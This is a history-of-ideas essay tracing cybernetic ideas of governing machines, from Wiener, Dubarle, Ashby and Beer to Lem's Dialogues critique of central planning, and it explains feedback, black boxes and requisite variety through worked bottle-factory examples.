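# Stanisław Lem's black-box regulators and government by machines no one understands

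## The idea of a governing machine, 1948–1960

A black-box regulator is a machine that keeps an economy or a society on course even though nobody, including its builders, can follow how it reaches its decisions. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem examined the idea in *Summa Technologiae*, a 1964 book about the distant future of technology. He thought a machine that ruled society was possible but undesirable. He also predicted, without recommending it, that societies would become so complex that control would pass to such machines anyway, while people formally kept the last word. Both claims belong to a debate that began in 1948, when a French friar reviewed an American mathematician's book.

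Lem (1921–2006) grew up in Lwów, then a Polish city and now Lviv in Ukraine. He began studying medicine there in 1940 and continued in Kraków after the war, when the Soviet Union annexed Lwów and his family had to leave. He skipped his final examinations so that the army could not keep him as a doctor. In Kraków he encountered cybernetics, the new science of control and communication, through a seminar for young researchers that Mieczysław Choynowski ran at the Jagiellonian University. As Majewski (2018) recounts in *Between an Animal and a Machine*, Choynowski wrote to institutions in Canada and the United States asking for books, and Lem learned English by working through one of them, Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*, with a dictionary. The seminar closed in 1950. Hardly anyone has studied Lem's contact with Polish cyberneticians after that, according to *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanisława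 Lema* (2025). Lem's *Summa Technologiae*, whose title plays on Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*, is a work of speculative nonfiction with chapters on biological and technical evolution, civilisations in space, machine intelligence, artificial realities and the redesign of the human body. Majewski reads it as a utopian project in which the human species takes charge of its own evolution. Lem discusses governing machines in the chapter on machine intelligence.

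### Feedback, regulators and black boxes

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the name "cybernetics" from the Greek word for a helmsman. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that Wiener did not know the physicist André-Marie Ampère had already used the French form in 1834, for the science of government. Wiener came to the subject through wartime work on a device to predict an aircraft's path so that gunners could hit it. Asaro writes in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that the device never worked very well, but that its designers came away convinced that feedback was the key to machines that pursue a goal.

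Feedback is the return of information about a system's results to the part that steers it. Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) uses the example of a household thermostat, which increases the flow of fuel when the house is colder than the temperature someone has set and cuts it when the house is warmer. Engineers call this feedback negative because the action always opposes the deviation. A thermostat is a regulator, meaning that it responds to disturbances, such as an open window or a cold night, to keep a chosen quantity within limits. Living bodies do the same with their own temperature, and physiologists call the result homeostasis. In 1948 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine to imitate homeostasis and named it the Homeostat. He later showed that a regulator needs enough different responses to offset the disturbances it faces. Lem would use "homeostat" for any self-regulating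 system.

Engineers had long built machines that regulated themselves. James Watt's steam engine had a governor, two balls on a spinning shaft that rose as the engine sped up and reduced the flow of steam. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the new step was to apply one analysis of purposeful behaviour to machines, animals and people.

A factory can work like the thermostat. Suppose a bottle factory sells 2,000 crates a week and wants to keep 5,000 in its warehouse. Every Monday a device counts the stock and orders the production lines to make 2,000 crates plus some multiple, *k*, of the shortage. The gap the following Monday is (1 − *k*) times the present gap. If *k* is one half, a shortage of 400 crates shrinks to 200, then to 100, and keeps halving. If *k* is 2.5, the device orders 1,000 extra crates for the same shortage, which leaves a surplus of 600. The next week it cuts production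 by 1,500 and ends up 900 short. Each correction makes the next error bigger, even though the device is working as designed.

Wiener gave the general condition under which feedback breaks down. If a device performs an operation *A* on its input, and the loop subtracts λ times the output from that input, the whole loop acts as *A*/(1 + λ*A*). It breaks down when λ*A* reaches −1, because the denominator becomes zero. The correction then comes back at full strength with the wrong sign and adds to the error. A badly designed thermostat can cause violent temperature swings in a house this way. Wiener compared them to the tremor of a patient with an injured cerebellum, whose hand swings past the cigarette he is reaching for, first on one side and then on the other.

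If the factory's manager never opens the casing of the ordering device, he sees only stock figures going in and production orders coming out. The device is a black box to him, even if after some months he can guess its orders in advance. In the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), Wiener defined a black box as an apparatus that performs a definite operation on its past and present inputs, but whose internal structure we need not know. He also described how to imitate one by feeding the same random signal into the black box and a set of devices of known structure, comparing the outputs, and adjusting the known devices until together they behave as the black box does. The copy may be built differently inside, so the manager could own a perfect imitation of his ordering device and still not know how the original works.

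### Dubarle's review

*Cybernetics* was published jointly in Paris and the United States on 22 October 1948. On 28 December, *Le Monde* printed a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar. Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique* describes him as a philosopher (1907–1987) trained in mathematical logic. The headline announced a new science and a step "towards the governing machine". As Triclot notes, hardly any computers in the present sense existed at the time, and France had none.

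Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints the review in full. Dubarle began with machines that engineers had built or could soon hope to build: a reading device for the blind, a sorter of library references, an aircraft predictor, an automatic office for postal cheques and a chess player. All of them gather data, work towards solving a set problem and, where necessary, carry out the solution. He then asked whether machines could do the same for human affairs that show some statistical regularity, such as markets and public opinion. A machine might collect information on production and trade, then calculate how the situation was most likely to develop, given that information, the average psychology of the population and the measures open to the authorities at a given moment. (Wiener's translation turned these "measures" into quantities that one can measure, which hides that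 the machine was to compare policies.) Dubarle then imagined an apparatus of state that covered every political decision, for one country among many or for a single world government. Such a *machine à gouverner* might make up for the plain inadequacy of politicians and their institutions, "for good or ill, who knows?"

The machine was to use game theory, the mathematics of choice among opponents that John von Neumann had developed. Dubarle treated government as a game with many leading players, a great deal of data and incomplete rules. Exact prediction was impossible, so the machine would have to work with probabilities, as the aircraft predictor already did. It would make the state the shrewdest player in each part of the game and the only coordinator of all the partial decisions. By outplaying everyone else, the state could then force them, without violence, to choose between almost immediate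 ruin and cooperation with the plan.

Dubarle doubted that this would happen soon, "perhaps fortunately". One obstacle was the volume of information. The harder one was the stability of the predictions, because the rules of the human game change during play, depending on the situations that arise and how players react to each result. He pointed to the Gallup poll's failure to foresee President Truman's re-election a few weeks before. Thermostats don't have this problem, because announcing the setting does not change how a house loses heat, whereas traders and voters do respond to forecasts about themselves.

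He could see only two ways to make the game stable. Either most players stayed sufficiently unaware of what was going on, and informed players exploited this and perhaps organised it, or people had enough goodwill to leave their decisions to a few leaders with arbitrary privileges. This frightened him. He thought the Leviathan of Thomas Hobbes, the all-powerful sovereign of seventeenth-century political theory, was a pleasant joke compared with the state he had in mind. He foresaw a world city in which deliberate injustice might be the only possible condition for the "statistical happiness of the masses". In practice, he proposed only that the teams working on cybernetics take on some serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

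In both of Dubarle's stable societies, somebody knows what is going on. His Leviathan is frightening because only a few people understand the game. He does not discuss a machine that nobody understands.

Dubarle himself soon cooled on the idea. In September 1950 he wrote in the journal *Esprit* that the resources for a scientifically effective government had scarcely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. Triclot argues that the fantasy had meanwhile had an influence, because it presented the computer as a tool for running organisations. There was a similar tendency in French engineering. Louis Couffignal, who led the main French project, modelled his calculating machine on an office full of clerks, without a stored program, and the project failed in 1952.

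### Wiener's reply

Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for general readers published in 1950 and later revised. He called the review "very penetrating" but disagreed about where the danger lay. He wrote that the real danger was that "a human being or a block of human beings" might use such machines to increase their control over everyone else, or that political leaders might, without using the machines, adopt techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He did not expect the governing machine to take control of humanity on its own, because it was far too crude to show even a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose.

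Wiener discounted machine rule for a statistical reason. No machine could yet take account of the enormous range of what people may do. It could dominate only a society in which the differences between individuals had shrunk to nothing, and no such society existed. This is Dubarle's worry about stability, approached from the other side. It is also a warning, since a ruler who wanted the machine to work would have a motive to make people more alike. Wiener thought both sides in the Cold War were already running a sort of *machine à gouverner*, made up of game theory and a machine-like group of men who used it to make policy. Handing decisions to "machines of flesh and blood", by which he meant government bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations, carried the same risk as handing them to metal ones.

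The reassurance rested on how crude the machines were, and Wiener hedged it with "yet" and "so far". His second argument in the same chapter does not depend on their crudeness. He argued that a decision machine that cannot learn will be completely literal-minded, so its owners must examine the laws of its action before they let it decide anything. A machine that can learn need not decide as they would have. Wiener compared the first kind to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He compared the second kind to the genie in the bottle.

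### Machines that act too fast

By the end of the decade Wiener had a working example of the second kind, a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel at IBM. The program gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and chose the move with the highest total. From time to time it stopped playing and searched the record of past games for the weights that best separated wins from losses. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat Samuel. Wiener (1960) used the program in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a *Science* article based on a December 1959 lecture, to argue against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what someone has put in. People who held that belief also assumed they could step in and change a machine's course at any time.

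Wiener conceded that people could probably understand any machine they built eventually. But a machine may finish its task long before they do, when criticism is too late to be useful. Automatic programming makes this worse because designers and operators no longer understand many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions. Wiener explained the problem in terms of feedback: a person supervising a machine is part of a control loop, and being able to switch the machine off does not help if he learns too late that he should. Similarly, patients with locomotor ataxia fall despite having sound muscles because they no longer sense where their limbs are.

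Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory. Its owner programs it for maximum productivity, and a huge stock of unsaleable bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Speed is only part of the problem. The owner has chosen the wrong goal and also left out feedback, since a weekly warehouse count that adjusted the production orders would have saved him. Wiener's military example is harder to fix because no comparable feedback is available until the war is over. Nobody can train a machine for nuclear war on real nuclear wars, so its programmers would have to use war games. If the rules for victory in the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules at the cost of national survival.

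In 1950 Wiener had worried mainly about people who would use machines against others, but by 1960 he saw the users themselves as the likely victims. The change was one of emphasis, since the earlier book had already discussed the monkey's paw and the genie, but it brought the problem much closer to the one Lem took up. Wiener compared it to the contradiction in slavery, where a master wants his slave to be both intelligent and subservient, which are not completely compatible. He advised that if a machine acts too fast or too irrevocably to be interrupted, its users "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". This advice is hard to follow, because the owner of the bottle factory presumably did want productivity when he set the program.

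## The black box in science and management, 1956–1966

While Wiener was warning the owners of fast machines, two Englishmen were working out how much an owner needs to know about a machine to control it. W. Ross Ashby, the psychiatrist who had built the Homeostat, asked what an outsider can learn about a device he cannot open, and how far he can control it. Stafford Beer, who ran a research group at a steel company, tried to use Ashby's results to design a factory that would run itself.

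Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) is a textbook for biologists that needs no mathematics beyond elementary algebra. Ashby was director of research at Barnwood House, a psychiatric hospital in Gloucester, and he wanted to know what principles a doctor must follow to restore normal function to a patient "of fearful complexity".

### What an outsider can learn

Ashby took the black box from electrical engineering. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* mentions a defective bomb-sight that was secret and sealed. Someone had to decide, without looking inside, whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. Ashby thought people were in this position most of the time. A child learns to work a door handle without seeing the latch, and even a bicycle is a black box, because nobody sees the forces between atoms that hold the metal together.

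The experimenter decides which inputs to vary and which outputs to read. Ashby pictures the inputs as levers and the outputs as dials. The experimenter moves the levers, at random if he knows nothing about the box, and writes down the positions of the levers and dials at each step. Everything he can know about the box comes from this record. He then checks whether the same lever position and dial reading always lead to the same next reading. If they do, he has the rule. If they don't, he can add more variables to his record, or give up on exact prediction and look for regularities in the averages.

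In one of Ashby's examples the levers have two positions and the dials four readings, so the rule has eight entries. A record of 17 steps fills in seven of them. The eighth stays blank because the box leaves its starting reading at once and no movement of the levers brings it back. Ashby calls such states inaccessible. A dramatic example is a new type of enemy mine that explodes under examination. Another is an animal that learns, since it cannot return to its untrained state. A psychologist can start again with another animal, but this is not possible with a national economy.

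The number of tests is a more general problem. Take a simple box with a row of on–off switches, one lamp and no memory, so that the lamp depends only on the current positions of the switches. With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ settings, and the lamp may be on or off at each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules. The experimenter has to try every setting, because the lamp could be on or off at any he leaves out. Five switches have 32 settings and about 4.3 billion possible rules, and at one test a second he finishes in about half a minute. Forty switches have about 1.1 trillion settings, which would take about 35,000 years at the same rate.

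Choosing the tests cleverly does not help. Each test halves the number of rules that fit the record, which is the most a yes-or-no answer can guarantee. Thirty-two halvings are enough to find one rule among 4.3 billion, but the forty-switch box has so many possible rules that it takes a trillion. The experimenter needs fewer tests only if he knows something about the box in advance, for instance that 37 of the switches are not connected to anything. Ashby makes the same exception for boxes of a familiar kind.

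Memory inside the box makes the problem harder. Suppose a box with five switches also contains ten hidden on–off elements that affect the lamp. The experimenter then has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations to examine instead of 32, and he cannot see the hidden elements and can control them only through the switches. If he doesn't know how many there are, no finite record of tests can establish the rule, because a box that has behaved consistently for a million tests may contain a counter that changes its behaviour on the next one.

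In Ashby's view, people appeal to a system's memory when they cannot observe all of it. He describes visiting a friend whose dog rushes to a corner and cringes when a car goes past. The behaviour makes no sense to the visitor until he hears that a car ran the dog over six months ago. Someone who could observe the dog's brain completely would not need the story, because the present state of the brain would explain the cringing. Observers who cannot see the whole system can often restore predictability by taking its past into account, though this requires a longer record. Ashby also designed a small machine with this kind of hidden complication, now known as the Ashby Box. Cretu (2019), in *Learning the Ashby Box*, infers from Ashby's journal that he may have meant it to represent the environment in which an artificial brain would have to work.

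Even a complete record of inputs and outputs would not reveal the mechanism inside a black box, just as Wiener's imitation of one does not. In Ashby's example, testing inputs and outputs cannot distinguish a heavy wheel on a spring from an electrical circuit adjusted to match it.

Ashby advised people studying very large systems to give up trying to know the whole. An astronomer with a cluster of 20,000 stars wants to know whether it will shrink into a ball or spread into a disc, not the path of every star. An observer may reduce an economy to two states, boom and slump. Such a simplification is useful if the simplified system still behaves predictably, and Ashby gives examples in which lumping the wrong states together destroys the regularity. He also points out that two observers who simplify the same system differently may describe contradictory behaviours and both be right. Anyone who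 steers an economy by a few indicators has therefore chosen one of many possible simplifications of it.

### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's best-known result concerns how much control is possible. He measured complexity by variety, the number of distinct states a thing can take, usually expressed as a logarithm, so that eight states make three bits. He treated regulation as a game in which a disturbance occurs, the regulator responds to it, and a table gives the outcome for each combination of disturbance and response. The aim is to have as few different outcomes as possible, ideally only the target.

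Suppose weekly orders at the bottle factory with the warehouse take one of eight values between 1,000 and 1,700 crates, the manager knows the week's orders before production starts, and the lines can run at only two speeds, 1,200 or 1,600 crates a week. The table gives the change in the stock.

| Orders for the week | Change in stock at 1,200 | Change in stock at 1,600 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
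| 1,000 | +200 | +600 | +200 |
| 1,100 | +100 | +500 | +100 |
| 1,200 | 0 | +400 | 0 |
| 1,300 | −100 | +300 | −100 |
| 1,400 | −200 | +200 | +200 |
| 1,500 | −300 | +100 | +100 |
| 1,600 | −400 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,700 | −500 | −100 | −100 |

If the manager always ran the lines at the same speed, the eight levels of orders would produce eight different outcomes. With two speeds he can reduce this to four, but no fewer. At either speed, every level of orders gives a different change in stock, so each speed can produce a given outcome for only one level of orders. Two speeds can therefore bring at most two levels of orders to the same outcome, which leaves at least four outcomes for the eight levels. To end every week with the same stock, he would need eight speeds.

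The general statement in logarithms is

*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses),

which here gives 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. It holds on the assumption that, for any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Often they don't. A tortoise's shell makes many different blows harmless without the tortoise doing anything. If each outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column of the table, the minimum falls by a further log *k*. If the factory's customers and warehouse absorbed the differences between neighbouring levels of orders, so that *k* was two, the manager might manage with two outcomes.

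The manager also has to know the orders in time. Ashby used Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication to prove a second version of the law, in which only the variety in the responses that depends on the disturbance counts towards the reduction. A manager who picked his speeds by tossing a coin would get no benefit from his one bit of variety. In Ashby's terms, a regulator can do no more than its capacity as a channel of communication allows. The law gives only a minimum, because it concerns how many responses there are and not whether they are the right ones. Two speeds that differed by a single crate would still leave eight outcomes. In the good regulator theorem, Ashby later addressed what a regulator must contain.

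The result is arithmetic about tables, so no experiment or invention can overturn it. Ashby compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot. He was less careful when he applied it to politics. He wrote that Hitler's control over Germany, in the sense of regulation, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", then conceded that the future would have to test this. The figure depends on treating Hitler alone as the regulator. If the regulator also includes the party, the police and the civil service, its variety is much larger, although Hitler's own contribution is no bigger.

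Under the law, someone who has too few responses to regulate a large system can accept worse results, acquire more responses, or discover that the disturbances are less varied than they looked. Ashby considered the last case the most interesting. A water bath disturbed 400 times in a year, each time by a draught, sunshine or a cold flask, could face 3⁴⁰⁰ different sequences of disturbances. A machine with three correct responses can handle them all because the same three disturbances keep coming back. The owner can build the machine once and leave the regulating to it. Ashby also had larger cases in mind, including an economist trying to prevent a slump and a sociologist who wants an organisation that will "bring harmony into society".

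Ashby drew two further consequences that matter for a machine in charge of society. The first is that a good regulator keeps information about disturbances from getting through. Passengers on a plane with a good automatic pilot cannot tell whether it is gusty outside, and the family of a skilled provider may live through hard times without noticing. People in the care of a good regulator would likewise learn little from their own circumstances about what it was protecting them from. The second is that if a regulator works perfectly, a person who only chooses the target has complete control over the outcome and needs to know nothing about the disturbances. The factory's owner could name a stock level and never look at an order book, which would serve him well as long as the regulator really was perfect and he had named the right quantity.

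### The intelligence amplifier

The law also suggested a way to get more out of a human controller. Ashby believed a machine could multiply a person's intelligence as an engine multiplies the strength of a bulldozer's driver. Time's *Intelligence Amplifier* reported the proposal, which appeared in the 1956 collection *Automata Studies*. Ashby started from the remark that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers". Producing answers is therefore easier than picking the right one. If intelligence is largely a power of selection, a machine with more of that power will do part of a person's thinking for him.

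*An Introduction to Cybernetics* explains how a machine can select an answer. One part goes through a series of states while another tests each state and vetoes those that fail, until one passes. The user supplies the test, so he must be able to say what would count as an answer, but he need not know the answer or understand how the machine reached it.

Ashby insisted that all the selection needed to make a choice must come from somewhere. Choosing one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits of selection, so a person who has made a two-bit choice and then a three-bit choice still has 0.7 bits to go. Another person, chance or a machine can supply the rest. A husband may decide that the new car must cost less than £1,000 and leave the other decisions to his wife, who may toss a coin between the last two models. The designer of an amplifier likewise makes a small selection himself, by fixing the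 test, and leaves a much larger one to the machine.

Whether this is practical depends on how the machine searches. Ashby imagined looking for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he took to be a choice of one from about 10⁷³. Testing a million atoms a second would take more than 10⁵⁷ centuries. Repeatedly dividing the universe in half and identifying the half that contains the atom would take about 243 steps, or just over four minutes at one step a second. This is a fair argument against giving up on large selections, but it assumes that the selector can tell which half the answer is in. Someone looking for a good economic policy can seldom rule out half of all policies with one question. If he can't, he has to test items one by one, and the random sequence that contains all the answers also contains vastly more wrong ones.

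### Beer's exceedingly complex systems

Beer (1926–2002) came to cybernetics from operational research, which applies mathematics to planning military and industrial operations. According to Pickering's *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), Beer's reaction on first reading Wiener in 1950 was "My God, I'm a cybernetician!" From 1956 to 1961 he led the Operational Research and Cybernetics Group at United Steel, which had more than seventy scientific staff in a Sheffield building he named Cybor House.

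Beer's first book, *Cybernetics and Management*, came out in 1959. Metaphorum's *Stafford Beer Bibliography to January 1994* (2022) lists translations into ten languages, including Polish and Russian. In the book, Beer sorted systems into simple, complex and exceedingly complex ones, but insisted that the classes shade into one another. A window catch and the toss of a penny are simple. Digital computers, the planets and warehouse stock control are complex, but the ordinary sciences can still describe and predict them. He gave only three examples of exceedingly complex systems, the brain, the company and the national economy, and made these the subject of cybernetics. Under this scheme, the bottle factory's stock control would be complex and the company that owns it exceedingly complex.

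Beer wrote that it did not seem reasonable to imagine that anyone would ever fully describe an economy. Pickering (2006), in *The Science of the Unknowable*, takes him to mean that such systems are unknowable in principle, which is a stronger claim. Beer was judging what people can expect to achieve. The arithmetic of black boxes supports that judgement quite well, but it does not support the idea that an economy has a special property that makes it unknowable. Even for a plain box with forty on-off switches and a lamp, testing every setting at one per second would take about 35,000 years.

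A manager cannot wait for a full description, so Beer corrected a model using its own record of errors, a method he said he had used successfully for ten years. Suppose that the planning office's model gives ten hours for a job, but jobs of this kind have recently taken twelve. The office multiplies its next estimate by 1.2. The extra two hours may come from worn rollers, a slow crane or a mistake in the arithmetic, and the office need not find out which. Beer spoke of "black boxing" everything the analysis had missed into a single correcting weight. The method applies feedback to forecasting, and it works as long as the causes of the error stay roughly the same. If the slow crane breaks down, the weight of 1.2 will be wrong until the office has new errors from which to correct it.

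### The steel mill

In June 1960, at a symposium on self-organisation at the University of Illinois, Beer presented a plan for a factory run this way throughout. Engineers were very interested in the automatic factory, in which machines would control other machines and move materials between them. Beer thought it was not automatic enough. He compared it to a dog whose spinal cord a surgeon has cut off from the higher brain, so that it keeps its reflexes but cannot adapt. He thought a radical change in the market would kill such a factory. He considered the few managers left at the top a poor substitute for a brain because they had only occasional and very thin connections to the rest of the factory.

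The brain he proposed had three parts. A "T-machine" would take in figures about the plant and its surroundings and find patterns in them, as the senses do. A "V-machine" would do the reverse, turning general instructions into specific orders for buying, production and stocks. A "U-machine" between them would search for a state in which the company and its environment could both remain stable.

Beer modelled the U-machine on Ashby's Homeostat. When an electric current in the Homeostat strayed outside set limits, a relay tripped and a switch changed the machine's internal resistance to the next value from a table of random numbers. This repeated until the current stayed within its limits. Ashby's first models had 25 such resistance settings. Two connected Homeostats would keep upsetting each other and changing settings until they reached a combination in which both were stable. Beer wanted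 the U-machine and the company's environment to settle down together in the same way, without either needing a description of the other.

Beer tried out the plan at the Templeborough Rolling Mills, a United Steel plant that made steel rods. His team sorted the data into 19 "sensations", such as tons bought, the cost of raw material and cash at the bank, and combined these into 12 measures, six for the company and six for its environment. Each measure depended on comparing expected with actual performance. The team had new values every day and plotted them on boards in an operations room for the managers. Beer called a chart of a year's values an encephalogram, after the recordings doctors make of brain waves, and hoped to find meaningful rhythms in it. *The Cybernetic Brain* finds no sign that he or anyone else took this further.

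Much of the "machine" was clerical work. According to Pickering, clerks processed the figures by rules the researchers had written, and Beer believed he could see how to automate the job. He thought the V-machine was feasible because it was mathematically equivalent to a T-machine. He had no design for the U-machine, so the mill's managers did its work by looking at the boards and deciding what to do. Beer had also not settled which quantity the brain was to keep within limits as a sign of the company's health. Profit is an obvious candidate, but Wiener's owner went bankrupt by making an obvious choice. Beer (2002) later wrote in *The Viable System Model* that he had "mapped" a model of the brain on to a company producing steel rods, and that is a fair description. He had a working measurement system with a daily display for the managers, but the self-regulating steel mill that Lem later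 criticised existed only on paper.

The plan kept people above the brain. Once the three machines worked, Beer wrote, management would for the first time be free to manage the control system instead of the company, in a language of its own. It could speed up or slow down the growth of the business and decide on "the deliberate creation or extinction of whole species", meaning kinds of production unit. Beer called these tasks eugenics. They are roughly the tasks of a board of directors, and they put the board in the position of Ashby's target-setter, who need not know about the disturbances. But the board would see the mill only through the machinery it was supposed to supervise. If the T-machine grouped its data badly, the directors would have no figures of their own with which to detect the error.

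### Ponds and chemical solutions

By the law of requisite variety, the U-machine would need an enormous number of possible states to cope with an economy. Beer did not want to assemble it from parts, because someone would then have to draw a blueprint. Computers were also very expensive. But nature is full of systems that have many states and keep themselves stable, and in the second half of the 1950s he searched among them for one that could run a factory.

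He worked on some of them with Gordon Pask, another British cybernetician. Their experiments with electrochemical systems, which Beer called "fungoids", probably went furthest. In the discussion at Illinois, Beer said that a dish of Pask's colloid, a fluid with fine particles suspended in it, might be doing the equivalent of inverting a matrix of the order of 20,000 at a cost of perhaps ten cents. "The only trouble," he said, "is you do not know what the answer is." He did not think this mattered, since the factory could use the answer without anyone reading it. He was making an engineer's case for building a regulator that no one understands.

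Beer's experiments with living things were less encouraging. He fed iron filings to *Daphnia*, a freshwater crustacean, so that electromagnets could pass signals to the colony and its movements could produce an electrical reading. Whatever organisation began to form then collapsed, apparently because the water filled with tiny magnets. He also tried *Euglena*, single-celled organisms that respond to light, using a lamp for the input and a photocell for the output. They were hard to culture and tended to "lie doggo". A colleague suggested using a whole ecosystem, so Beer stocked a large tank from ponds in Derbyshire and Surrey and connected it in the same way. In 1962 he reported that he tinkered with it "from time to time in the middle of the night".

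He had also considered mice, rats, pigeons, bees, ants and termites, and had designed several machines on paper with Pask, but they built none of them. In one successful attempt, he got children, presumably his own, to solve simultaneous equations by rewarding and correcting them, without teaching them the mathematics. Decades later he recalled that one biological computer of the 1950s had taken four hours over an equation that a bright schoolchild could solve in four minutes at most.

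The idea was more reasonable than it looks. *The Cybernetic Brain* compares the pond to the human body. People would probably soon die if they had to control their temperature and every other bodily variable consciously. A system can therefore regulate something that nobody, including its owner, could regulate consciously.

Pickering attributes the failure to practical difficulties, above all that Beer never found a useful way to connect a sufficiently complex living system to a factory. By Ashby's second version of the law, the connection was probably most of the problem. A pond has plenty of variety, but only the part that depends on what happens in the mill can help to regulate the mill. The organisms in the pond evolved to keep themselves alive, and the price of steel rods doesn't affect them. Beer's answer was mutual veto, in which trouble in the mill would disturb the pond and the pond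 would keep changing until the trouble stopped. This requires a working channel in both directions. It also requires a mill that can withstand the trials, since every setting the pond went through before it stabilized would have determined a real week's buying and production.

Beer did this research in his spare time, without the endowed project he thought it needed, and published his last report on it in 1962. He had left United Steel in 1961 to found a consulting firm. He next developed a model of organisations, which he took to Chile in 1971. In it he no longer tried to do without people, and gave human managers the role he had intended for the pond.

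## Lem on central planning, 1957–1972

In *Dialogues* (1957), Lem argued that centrally planned economies had a brain at the centre but no reflexes. Three years later, Beer described the opposite defect in the automatic factory, which he compared to a dog that had kept its reflexes but lost its brain. *Dialogues* consists of eight conversations in which the wise Philonous instructs the eager Hylas, names Lem took from the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley.

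Majewski recounts that a philosophical dictionary published in Warsaw in 1955 had called cybernetics "a reactionary pseudoscience". Few Polish readers knew anything about the subject when the book came out, and its few reviewers made little of it. The first six dialogues are about consciousness and whether it could exist in a machine, and only the seventh and eighth are about society. Some later critics treated the first six as a smokescreen for the attack on central planning in the seventh. Majewski finds it hard to believe that Lem wrote a whole book to smuggle in one attack. *Rozważania o filozofii umysłu na podstawie Dialogów Stanisława Lema* (Owczarek, 2018) also rejects the political reading and argues that Lem was asking whether a human mind could move to an electronic brain.

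### Late responses

Philonous describes society as a network of feedback loops. When a loop responds late, the system starts to oscillate. In a market economy, supply follows demand after a delay, so producers make too much and then lay off workers, who buy less, and demand falls further. Hylas asks whether crises are capitalism's epilepsy, and Philonous agrees, with some reservations.

Animal populations last only if they are stable, but an unstable society can last a long time because rulers can hold it together by force. Philonous compares this to a machine that uses part of its power to suppress its own vibrations and has less left for useful work. The harm is worse in a society, because the parts that lose their freedom are people. A gentler method is to change the feedback loop. Philonous credits the economist John Maynard Keynes with doing this before cybernetics existed. Investment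 depends on expected profits, which depend on the state of the market, which depends on investment. Of these, investment is the easiest for a government to control, so the state should spend more when purchasing power falls.

Philonous did not think this would save capitalism. He argued that automation makes goods cheaper but puts people out of work, and people without wages cannot buy what a fully automatic factory makes. He expected the critical stage within twenty years, but it had not come by 1977. The argument also leaves out the new kinds of work that people might find.

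### The long way through the centre

In the capitalist model, most economic links are local. A shopkeeper who runs out of bottles orders more because it pays him to, without anyone in the capital having to know. In the centrally planned model, the same information goes from the periphery to the centre and comes back as an instruction. Decisions also tend to move upward, partly because workers and officials have less personal reason to act on what they see. The few people at the top eventually receive more than they can handle, so they enlarge the administration, which adds relay stations and delay. Philonous compares the result to an animal that has to control its heartbeat, breathing and blood chemistry consciously, and can do nothing else.

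Lem gives no figures, but the bottle factory can illustrate the effect. Suppose a fire destroys 400 crates and the ordering device corrects half of the shortage each week. Now suppose a ministry places the orders by the same rule, using stock figures that are three weeks old.

| Week | Gap with current figures | Gap with figures three weeks old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 short | 400 short |
| 1 | 200 short | 400 short |
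| 3 | 50 short | 400 short |
| 4 | 25 short | 200 short |
| 5 | 13 short | none |
| 6 | 6 short | 200 surplus |
| 8 | 2 short | 500 surplus |
| 12 | almost none | 50 short |
| 15 | almost none | 600 short |

By week 5 the warehouse has the right stock, but the ministry is reading the report from week 2 and orders another 200 crates. The next shortage is bigger than the one the fire caused. In symbols, if *g*(*t*) is the shortage in week *t*, *k* the share of it that the ministry corrects and *d* the delay in weeks, then

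*g*(*t* + 1) = *g*(*t*) − *k* *g*(*t* − *d*).

The swings grow if *k* exceeds 2 with no delay, 1 with a one-week delay, about 0.62 with two weeks and about 0.45 with three. The ministry can avoid growing swings by correcting only a quarter of the reported gap, but the shortage then takes seven weeks to clear and is followed by a surplus of up to 150 crates. A longer delay therefore forces the planner to choose between sharp corrections and slow ones. Real factories make this worse because they depend on one another. Philonous describes plants that stand idle for lack of parts, which discourages workers who can do nothing about it and lowers output further.

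Hylas objects that capitalism also has enormous organisations, and they seem to work. Philonous replies that customers put constant pressure on them, and that a bureaucratic travel agency would go bankrupt, whereas a ministry can keep growing. Hylas then points out that animals have a central nervous system. Philonous concedes that he had simplified, but says this system mainly manages how the animal interacts with its surroundings, while reflexes and local links between tissues do most of the internal regulation.

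### Information that never arrives

Faster reporting would not solve another problem with the planned economy. A factory manager is responsible for fulfilling the plan, not for whether anyone wants the goods, so demand has less effect on supply even inside the factory. The authorities also block information that contradicts the plan, including evidence of shortages and public discontent, so the ministry's stock figures may be false as well as old. Philonous tells Hylas to imagine a seasick passenger who learns that the captain has made seasickness a capital offence. With enough willpower the passenger may show no symptoms, but the ship is still rolling.

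Philonous compares the government to a man who starts a steam engine without a governor and insists that it needs none. As the engine speeds up, the building shakes. The man first pretends that nothing is wrong, then braces the walls with iron rails, and finally cuts the steam. When the engine runs too slowly, he opens the valve again. His adjustments of the valve correspond to the political line, which alternately tightens and loosens. Officials blamed each change on somebody's personal failings, such as dogmatism or a petty-bourgeois attitude, and Philonous thinks this kept them from looking for a cause in the structure of the system.

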